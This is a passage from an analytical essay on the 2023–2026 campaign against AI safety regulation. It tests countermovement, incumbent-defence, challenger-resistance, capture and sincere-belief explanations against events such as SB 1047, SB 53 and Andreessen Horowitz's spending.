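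Neither side can prove regulatory capture without first showing which policy serves the public. If frontier models could soon help someone start a pandemic, weak rules are the ones that reflect capture. If that danger is remote, strict rules that burden open developers look more suspect. People often make the accusation instead of arguing about risk, but judging it requires settling how large the risk is.

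### Why the campaign arose when it did

Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions for a countermovement (early success by the movement it opposes, threatened interests and available allies) explain the campaign's timing better than Fligstein and McAdam's field theory does. Andreessen's first long essay on AI followed the Senate hearing, the investors' letter followed Biden's order, and the campaign against SB 1047 followed the bill's introduction. Field theory's account of outside shocks also fits these events, but it would fit almost any other sequence too.

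The founders of e/acc are an exception, since they organized in 2022, when the safety movement had won very little. The spending is also hard to explain as defence, because it was highest in 2025 and 2026, after safety advocates had lost both SB 1047 and Biden's order. The campaign still faced a threat, as New York's legislature had passed a strict bill in June 2025, but it had also gained allies in the White House. The investors probably mobilized because of the threat and kept expanding the campaign because of the opportunity. But cryptocurrency was an equally important reason for Andreessen Horowitz to enter politics.

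The theory is also rather easy to satisfy. With fifty state legislatures at work, a safety movement is nearly always succeeding somewhere.

A countermovement need not side with incumbents or challengers. Goldstone and Useem observe that some simply oppose a particular group or social change. This describes the coalition of 2023 to 2026 quite well, because it included Meta, two-person start-ups, university researchers and anonymous enthusiasts, who held very different positions and agreed mainly in opposing AI safety regulation.

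### Sincere believers

Goldstone and Useem also complain, too strongly, that Fligstein and McAdam neglect values and identity "entirely". The original article discusses shared meanings and collective identities at length, but mostly as things that skilled leaders create to win cooperation. Goldstone and Useem think that values affect what people do independently of their position, and help determine which side they join.

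One way to separate values from interests is to look at people whose interests changed. LeCun argued for open research before Meta had any commercial reason to give away language models, and continued to do so after he left the company. Meta defended openness while trying to weaken OpenAI's business, but prepared to keep its best models private when it had models worth selling. Values therefore explain LeCun's position better than Meta's. On the other side of the debate, Hinton gave up his job at Google to warn about AI, which is also hard to explain by self-interest.

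The founders of e/acc are harder to judge, because one of them, Guillaume Verdon, had a start-up to promote almost from the beginning. But many of their followers, who supplied much of the campaign's language, had nothing to gain except the company of people who admired engineers. A theory based only on positions and resources explains little about their involvement.

However, belief cannot explain the campaign's scale. LeCun and the e/acc founders would have held the same views without Andreessen Horowitz, but they could not have paid for a network of super PACs. The funders also chose to spend their money on campaigning for preemption, which few of the movement's early writers had mentioned, rather than on research into the decentralized defences that Vitalik Buterin wanted.

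### What would count against each reading

Goldstone and Useem consider Fligstein and McAdam's propositions too vague to test, and suggest naming in advance the events that a theory rules out. This is useful here because an analyst who is free to choose the boundaries of the field can classify almost any company as an incumbent.

- **Defence by incumbents.** This reading would be wrong if the organizers had little influence over the rules when they started, or if the most powerful companies took opposite sides. Both were largely true. It would gain support if documents showed that Meta or Google had directed the investors' early efforts, but none has appeared.
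- **Resistance by challengers.** It counts against this reading if the campaigners opposed rules that spared start-ups. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz praised its provisions for small companies but still objected that it regulated how developers build AI and encouraged other states to do the same. Researchers could also check whether any small laboratory has given up frontier training because of the law. If none has, the fear of entrenchment was exaggerated, at least for mild rules.
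- **Capture by Anthropic.** The charge would be hard to maintain if the company supported tests that its own models might fail and its competitors' would pass. It would become much more credible if Anthropic accepted weaker duties for itself in return for limits on open models.
- **A countermovement.** If the spending continued at the same level after legislators everywhere had stopped proposing safety rules, threat could not be the explanation. That has not happened yet, so nobody can say.
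- **Sincere belief.** People who hold a view for its own sake should keep it when it becomes expensive. The open-weights companies will face this test if one of them builds a model far better than its competitors' and has to decide whether to give it away.
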